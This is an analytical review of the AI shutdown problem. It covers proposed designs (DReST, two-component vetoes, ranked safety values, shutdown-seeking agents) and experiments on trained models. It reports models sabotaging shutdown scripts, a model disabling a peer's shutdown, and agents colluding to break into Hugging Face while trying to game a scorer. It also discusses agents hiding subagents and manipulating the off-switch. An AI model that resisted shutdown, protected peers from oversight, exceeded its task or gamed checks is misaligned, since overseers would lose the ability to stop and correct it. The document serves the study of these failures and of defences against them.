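Ignoring those probabilities can make the agent less useful. Suppose it can finish a small job that yields 5 paperclips if it is shut down today and 6 if it is shut down tomorrow, or start a bigger job that yields none if it is shut down today and 12 if it is shut down tomorrow. An agent that weights the two shutdown times equally starts the bigger job, even if its operators have said they will almost certainly switch it off today. If the chance of shutdown today is 99%, that choice cuts the expected number of paperclips from 5.01 to 0.12.

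### Training agents to vary the length of their lives

An agent that lacks a preference between a shorter and a longer life will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, and trainers can reward that variation directly. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agents collected coins on small grids and could choose how long they lived. DReST rewards an agent for collecting coins well given the length it has chosen, and reduces the reward if it keeps choosing the same length.

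Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with a full reward of 1 each, and the trainer multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every earlier round in which the agent chose the same length. An agent that always picks the long life collects about 6.5 in total, while one that tosses a fair coin each round collects about 8.0 on average. If the agent can't remember earlier rounds, it does best by choosing at random.

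Thornley and colleagues scored the agents on usefulness, meaning how well they pursue the goal within each length, and on neutrality, meaning how randomly they choose between lengths. The agents learned to be useful and neutral. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tried the method with larger learning systems. On a test set of grids, DReST agents scored 11% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents with one standard training algorithm (PPO) and 18% higher with another (A2C).

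They also fine-tuned language models and tested them in a setting unlike their training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen without DReST | Qwen with DReST | Llama without DReST | Llama with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

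The figures that Cullen and colleagues report are encouraging but fall short of the theory. An agent that followed Neutrality+ would never pay to influence its shutdown, and the trained Qwen model still did so with an average probability of 0.30. (One version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* names the models as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses a different set, including Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-20b.)

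*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have a high safety tax, meaning they make models perform worse. The coin-collecting agents did not perform worse, but grids of coins contain few situations like the one with the two jobs, where an agent has to know how long it is likely to have before shutdown.

### Subagents and swaps under same-length preferences

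Neutrality+ concerns how long the agent runs, so it does little to constrain machines that keep running after the agent shuts down. Suppose the paperclip agent can build a factory that ignores the shutdown button. If its utility function counts paperclips made after its own shutdown, the factory raises the total whether the agent runs for a short time or a long one, so the agent prefers to build it. If only paperclips made before the agent's shutdown count, it gains nothing from what the factory makes later. But it still has no reason to spend an afternoon fitting an off-switch, because that would mean fewer paperclips however long the agent runs. It therefore leaves the switch out, as the indifferent agent does.

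Thornley replies that building a capable subagent would probably mean training one, so the agent would face its own alignment problem. He also thinks people can watch for new agents, and train against making them, more easily than they can watch for every form of shutdown resistance. Since the agent won't give up anything to avoid an early shutdown, it won't give up anything to keep a subagent secret, so people should notice the subagent.

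That last reply holds only if the penalty for discovery is an early shutdown. People who find the factory may dismantle it and leave the agent running. The agent would have fewer paperclips in a life of the same length, which it prefers to avoid, so it has a reason to hide the factory. Training the agent not to create new agents also brings back Armstrong's problem of deciding what counts as one.

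The standard worry about preferential gaps is that they could lead an agent to lose out through trades. It might swap a short life with nine paperclips for a long life with five, then swap that for a short life with eight. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with one paperclip fewer than it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can keep its gaps and avoid such losses by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the short life with eight paperclips, because it had already given up the one with nine.

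*What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a subtler difficulty called trammelling. An agent with gaps may accept no overall shift between short lives and long ones, and still manipulate the button to get better versions of each. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent receives a big order or a small one:

| | Paperclips with early shutdown | Paperclips with late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
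| Big order | 1 | 9 |
| Small order | 3 | 4 |

In one example, people plan to press the shutdown button early during a big order and late during a small one. If the agent leaves this plan alone, it makes 1 paperclip in a short life and 4 in a long one. If it reverses the plan, it makes 3 in a short life and 9 in a long one. The chance of early shutdown is 50% either way, so the whole gain comes from controlling when the button is pressed. Under both Timestep Dominance and Neutrality+, the agent should reverse the plan.

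This is managing the news, as with fixed-weight mixing. Thornley again replies that the agent won't give anything up to conceal what it is doing. But in this example, concealment might make the swap work, and the swap is worth giving something up for.

Self-modification is less of a threat with a neutral agent than with an indifferent one. A neutral agent that rewrote itself as an ordinary maximiser would spend its first day blocking the button, and would make 0 or 2 paperclips instead of 1 or 3. The neutral agent considers that worse at both lengths, so it has a reason to stay as it is.

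### Two component agents with opposite beliefs

John Wentworth and David Lorell wanted an agent that obeys the button, doesn't interfere with it, and makes every agent it builds do the same. Their design divides the decision between two component agents, each with a veto. As in causal indifference, each imagines an intervention on the button. One maximises $U_N$ as though the button were fixed unpressed, and the other maximises $U_S$ as though it were fixed pressed. The two then bargain, and if they can't agree on an action, the whole agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

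Each component is sure that the button will end up in the state it imagines, so they readily make a bet. The normal component promises to obey the shutdown component if somebody presses the button, which it thinks will never happen. The shutdown component is sure that somebody will press the button, so it promises to obey the normal component if nobody does. Once the button's true state is known, the winner takes control. Neither component tries to influence the button, because neither believes that it can be influenced.

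Suppose doing nothing on the construction site scores 0 for both components. The software that ignores shutdown is worth 10.1 to the normal component and −1000 to the shutdown component, so the shutdown component vetoes it. The obedient software is worth 10 to the normal component and 1 to the shutdown component, so both accept it. The veto therefore gives the agent a reason to give up 0.1 units for a machine that people can stop, which Theorem 6 showed utility indifference does not do.

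The veto can also stop the agent from working at all. If the obedient software were worth −1 to the shutdown component, that component would prefer an idle site and veto the software too. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that $U_S$ has to allow for something better than doing nothing. They also leave the bargaining mechanism open, and *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* argues that Nash bargaining, a well-known candidate, fails. This method picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over the default. If another design for the cranes were worth 5 to the normal component and 3 to the shutdown component, its product would be 15, compared with 10 for the obedient software. The agent would choose it and get half as much built.

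Critics found a loophole that combines trade with a subagent. Suppose people can press the button in any of several rounds. The normal component proposes a helper that will serve $U_S$ forever if somebody presses the button in round one, and $U_N$ forever otherwise. The shutdown component is certain of a press in round one, so it agrees. If nobody presses then, the helper ignores the button and may eventually destroy it. The basic model avoids this problem only because it has a single round. For longer tasks, Wentworth and Lorell suggest a separate component for each time at which somebody might first press. That closes the loophole but gives more components a veto, and a component that expects shutdown tomorrow may block an investment that pays off next week.

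Wentworth agreed that the shutdown component does nothing to protect the button. The component prevents the agent from building pure $U_N$-maximisers, but it wouldn't veto removing the button, since it believes that the press will happen anyway. The agent could lock the button in a vault where nobody can reach it but the agent can still read it accurately. The agent would also lose bets to anyone who understands that pushing a button makes it go down. One suggested repair adds a component with accurate beliefs that only tries to win the agent's internal bets, but nobody has worked out whether this would bring back a motive to control the button.

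### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi also proposes replacing the single reward function with five separate utility functions, in order of priority: deference to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded reward for the task. The weights on the higher functions are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a real violation of the priorities above it.

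This kind of agent cares about tampering for its own sake, so the First Theorem does not apply to it. Its preferences also have no gaps that a trade could close. It judges a proposed rewrite of its own code by its present ranking, in which no number of paperclips makes up for losing the off-switch. Nayebi extends his guarantees to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The chance of a violation stays bounded even with some error in the agent's learning and planning.

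The size of the weights matters for an agent that can never be certain. Suppose the whole task is worth at most 1 and losing the off-switch is worth −10. The agent will abandon the task for any precaution that cuts the chance of losing the switch by more than ten percentage points. If the loss is worth −1,000,000, a reduction of just over one in a million is enough, and the agent may never make any paperclips. A strict ranking with no finite weights would be worse, because even the smallest reduction in that chance would take priority over the task.

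Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the result will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and disables the agent's own off-switch if the program stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore solve the halting problem. Over a fixed number of steps the question is decidable, and Nayebi describes conditions under which a checker can answer it efficiently.

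The limit applies to arbitrary programs, so it is less of a problem for an agent that designs its own subagents. Such an agent can restrict itself to programs simple enough to check. But if it needs a more capable subagent than that, or uses one built by someone else, its preference ranking gives it a reason to care about the off-switch without any information about whether the switch will work.

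### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept the conclusion of the First Theorem and try to make use of it. They propose an agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown. People block its access to the shutdown button and offer access in return for work, such as making paperclips. If they fear that the agent might learn to hack, they can keep the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An agent that learns to hack would then open the safe and shut itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire.

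The goal of shutting down is also unusually unlikely to lead to endless checking, because an agent that has shut down can't check anything, and a running agent can be certain that it hasn't succeeded yet. Goldstein and Robinson recognise that the details of the goal matter. An agent that wants a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to protect itself while it is off. One that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure every copy is gone.

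Soares and colleagues had rejected such agents because they would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. An agent built to draw cute animals might, for example, produce disturbing pictures until its users switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is safe, since people can adjust the agent's surroundings and start again. They suggest responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which reduces the agent's computing power to a level where it barely runs and can't do anything to speed up the process. Good work would then be the quicker route to shutdown. This is a reasonable answer for a picture generator, but if an agent could threaten more serious harm, people might shut it down quickly anyway.

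Usefulness is another concern. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose reward is zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else. It shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but does no work. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents mainly to test the development process, then building agents with other goals once it seems safe. They concede that the deployed agents would then have no tripwire.

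Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes keeping the task as a secondary goal and putting the agent inside two nested sandboxes, with the off-switch between them. Any capability that worries people should be enough to escape the inner sandbox, and the outer one should be as strong as possible. He sketches a proof that people would then never create a dangerous AI, and is frank about how much it assumes:

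- Every dangerous level of capability lies above a lower level that is enough to reach the switch.
- People test an AI somewhere between those levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI goes straight to the switch and presses it.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

The last assumption may be the least realistic, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer raises this possibility himself.

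Shutdown-seeking agents may also resist correction. If people try to replace the shutdown goal, the agent has a reason to resist, because it would then be less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson accept this because they think people can still switch the agent off.

Subagents are a more serious problem. If people promise to shut the agent down once it has made enough paperclips, it has a reason to build specialised paperclip machines that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would face the same risks as human designers, since its subagent might learn the wrong goal. They expect the agent to want a safe subagent and to see that giving it a shutdown goal is a good general way to get one. But human designers worry about unsafe machines because they have to live with what those machines do. The agent needs its paperclip machines to behave only until somebody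 presses the button, because what they do afterwards doesn't affect whether it achieves its goal.

An agent that cares about staying off might have a use for subagents after its shutdown too. Conitzer warns that it might release other powerful AIs into the world beforehand to make sure the shutdown succeeds. If people could restart the agent next week, a machine that guards the power cable would raise the agent's chances of staying off.

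## Tests on trained agents

Unlike the agents in the theorems, a language model (a network trained to predict text and then to follow instructions) has no utility function that someone wrote down. Its developers can't look inside it to see what it maximises, if it maximises anything. An experiment can therefore show only whether a trained system behaves as a maximiser would, and the behaviour may have another cause.

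The experiments on impact measures and on training for same-length preferences tested remedies. Other researchers have looked for the problems those remedies address, starting with agents that overrun their targets.

### Overshooting a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models goals that, like body temperature, have an ideal level. They tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four text-only tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model on each task. At every step, the model received the current state, its latest rewards and the full history, and returned one or two whole numbers.

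| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One level | Keep a randomly drifting quantity near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two levels | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both models drove one quantity far above its target in some runs |
| Renewable stock | Harvest steadily without running the stock down | Claude took too much and GPT-4o mini too little |
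| Two totals | Share up to ten units a step between two totals, with diminishing returns | Both models tended to put everything into one total |

The paper gives no failure rates. Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand, published examples of the failures, and noted that some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averaging the runs would hide the failures, because they begin at different steps and can affect either quantity. That is a good reason not to average, but they could still have counted the failures. Without a count, nobody can tell how common the problem is. Pihlakas (2025) later proposed an automatic detector that would provide this count in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*.

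The most extreme published example comes from GPT-4o mini on the two-level task, where each level had a target of 100. The model earned 1 for each unit it added. Once a level was more than 10 above its target, the model also lost 10 at every step for each unit of the excess.

| Step | Units added to the second level | Distance from target | Penalty at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
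| 31 | 15 | 309 | 3,090 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 | 10,380 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | 109,840 |

At step 99, the model earned 325 for adding to the level and lost 109,840 for the excess. A maximiser would have added nothing and waited for the level to drift down. The rising numbers do resemble those of a runaway optimiser, as the paper says of such runs, but in Bostrom's argument an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips keeps ten in the tray and spends its surplus resources on checking them, not on making thousands more.

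Other failures look even less like maximising. In one run of the harvesting task, GPT-4o mini ended by taking 2, 3 and 4 units over and over, although the stock was full and, by the paper's growth formula, the model could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing it. In a run of the two-totals task, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first total from step 11 onwards. By the end, ten more units would have earned almost seven times as much in the other total. A hint in the instructions about balancing the totals improved results but didn't eliminate the failures.

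Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may be copying their own recent answers. A model that continues whatever sequence is in its history will keep repeating 2, 3, 4, and if the numbers happen to start rising, it will keep raising them. They also suggest that the models may have learned a general habit of treating more as better, or that training may have taught them to add rewards in a way that favours extremes.

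Pihlakas plans to test the first explanation by showing the model only the current state, which is enough information to choose well but leaves no history to copy. If the overshooting stopped, copying would be the likely cause. If the model kept adding to a level already far too high, a learned preference for more would be more plausible.

The one-level task is the closest to the ten-paperclip agent, and both models handled it. Their success is weak evidence about over-verification, because the task reports the exact level and offers nothing to inspect, buy or build, so a model that tended to keep checking would have had no way to do it. The results do show that, at least in these two models, clear instructions that specify the right amount don't guarantee bounded behaviour over a long run.

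### Blocking shutdown to finish a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can control advanced AI systems, tested the prediction that an agent will resist being switched off before it has finished its task. In the test, a model answers a series of simple questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learns that the next time it uses the command, a script will shut it down. Palisade counts the model as resisting if it still answers later questions.

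CleanTechnica's *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (2025) quotes the abstract of the resulting paper. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even when instructed not to interfere with it, in some cases up to 97% of the time.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance to shutdown. The model is told both to answer the questions and to allow the shutdown, and it may be unclear which takes priority. The researchers analysed Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

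Palisade also tried clearer wording. In one prompt, reproduced in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, it told the model to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and said that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell in most cases. But according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, OpenAI's o3 continued to sabotage the shutdown, and Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%. The rise may be noise, but unclear instructions can't explain a rate that stays above 90% with the clearer wording.

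The ambiguity explanation therefore works for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's finding is evidence against a survival instinct in Gemini, but it is compatible with Omohundro's reasoning. His chess robot has no survival instinct and resists being unplugged because it would then win fewer games. A model that blocks a script so that it can finish its questions is doing something similar.

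Gemini's behaviour changed more easily than the theory predicts. A maximiser with a fixed utility function for answering questions would treat a sentence about priorities in its prompt as a fact about its surroundings, whereas Gemini seems to have treated it as part of its goal. By adding that sentence, the researchers in effect ranked shutdown above the task, as Nayebi's design does.

Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would "never run again" after shutdown, as TRT World reports. The experiment can't separate three possible explanations. The models may wish to survive. They may care only about finishing their questions, which a permanent shutdown would prevent but a temporary one might only delay. Or the dramatic wording may prompt them to imitate the many stories in which machines fight for their lives.

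*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. This doubt seems right, because a model that skips a shutdown script in a quiz hasn't had to weigh anything serious against finishing the quiz.

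The test also covers only part of what utility indifference is meant to achieve. It measures whether a model prevents a shutdown, but not whether it would cause one, and the model gives up little by resisting. In Cullen and colleagues' tests of same-length preferences, resisting did require giving up more.

The wording of the task also matters in other tests. Fortune (2026) reports that another Google DeepMind team looked at prompts that stress the goal's importance. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. The team said that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

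Dawn Song told Fortune that the prompts in her team's experiment contained no such emphasis either. Her team, at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, tested whether models would protect *other* models from shutdown. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had a good history. The theory of convergent means doesn't obviously predict this, because the other model was a peer and not a helper that Gemini had started for its own purposes. Something closer to learned loyalty may explain it better. For anyone relying on off-switches, such active sabotage is worse than the neglect that Theorem 6 describes.

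### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents that went far beyond their assigned task.

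The task came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a given flaw in sample software and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway, and hoped that material held by Hugging Face would reveal how the automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think this was the main motive, more than stealing the answers. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

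This case somewhat resembles the laboratory that recounts paperclips. Passing the test was a bounded goal, and within hours of making contact the agents had found a way to produce the required proof without doing the task. They kept working because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents spent days on this problem, although as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had set up no such check.

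But these agents expected to fail, whereas the paperclip agent is almost certain that it has succeeded. Wanting to pass is enough to explain their effort, so the incident isn't evidence that a system would make the same effort to remove a tiny remaining doubt.

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a simple maximiser either. Several experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task to gain information for the others. Coordinators sent recruiters to find volunteers, often agents with little of their budget left. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to volunteer, unless it had no chance of passing anyway.

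OpenAI's evaluation launched the agents, and the coordinators gave work to agents that were already running. The most prominent coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. This is overreach on a large scale, but it isn't the building of subagents. (Some agents did arrange for automated reports to reach the others after their own runs had ended. A simple process of that kind is a subagent only in the broadest sense.)

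A rule against creating new agents would not have prevented any of the recruiting. Armstrong's list of possible subagents included employees, and the coordinators had found something much like a workforce. They also developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP for managing shared equipment. These helped the agents avoid interfering with one another and had nothing to do with obeying people.

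The incident was an accident rather than an experiment, so there is no comparison group of identical agents given tasks they could complete. It also doesn't give a reliable rate of overreach. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, but most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the discussion, and some may never have found it. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and they had so many records that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

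### Do limits reach the subagents?

Theorem 6 predicts that an indifferent agent will leave the off-switch out of a subagent if including one requires any sacrifice. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether trained agents pass limits or stop orders on to the subagents they start. This is surprising, because starting subagents has become routine. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that can start subagents.

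How a limit reaches a subagent depends on the software. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts without its parent's conversation, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If a user tells the parent to leave a folder alone, that rule will reach the subagent only if the parent includes it in the subagent's instructions or something else in the system enforces it. The handbook recommends that every such brief state which tools the subagent may use and when it should stop. The parent can also start a "fork", which inherits everything.

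An agent that inherits another's full history may also copy its mistakes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested models that took over a simulated stock-trading job from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, along with its history. Recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal when they did the job from the start, but they were prone to drift after reading the record of an agent that had drifted. Stating the goal more explicitly helped some of them. The test covered successors rather than subagents, and goals rather than stop orders, but it suggests that a subagent can receive the right instruction and still follow the example of the agent whose history it inherits.

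*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. One agent receives a harmful task and may refuse it, handle it alone, forward it unchanged, or forward an altered version that leaves out sensitive context. The second agent sees only what the first one sends. A researcher could use the same setup with a harmless task that includes a limit, and check whether the first agent passes the limit on. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, instructs the parent agent to give its subagents explicit constraints and limitations. Passing these on would show that a model can follow such an instruction, but not whether it would pass limits on without one.

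A test of Theorem 6 would also have to make the off-switch use up something the agent needs. The agent could have a fixed number of steps for a job that needs a long-running helper, and giving the helper a working stop command could take some of those steps. The researcher would then vary how many steps the command takes. An indifferent maximiser would omit the command if it took even one step that could otherwise improve the result. An agent that valued people's ability to stop its helpers would omit it only when it took many steps. A model that was merely copying the habits of human programmers might include it equally often, however many steps it took.

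Developers can avoid depending on the parent's choice by building limits into the software that starts the subagents. Google's Gemini CLI gives each subagent its own deadline and maximum number of turns, with one last turn to produce an answer when the time runs out. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents and twenty running at once, though one of its modes doesn't enforce the limit of twenty. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a permission system in which an agent can give a helper only some of its own permissions and can make them expire at a set time.

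Permissions of this kind would stop a confined agent from starting an unconfined helper through the official channel, but they apply only to helpers that the software recognises. An agent allowed to write code and rent a server can leave a program running there with no deadline, and the software won't count it as a subagent.
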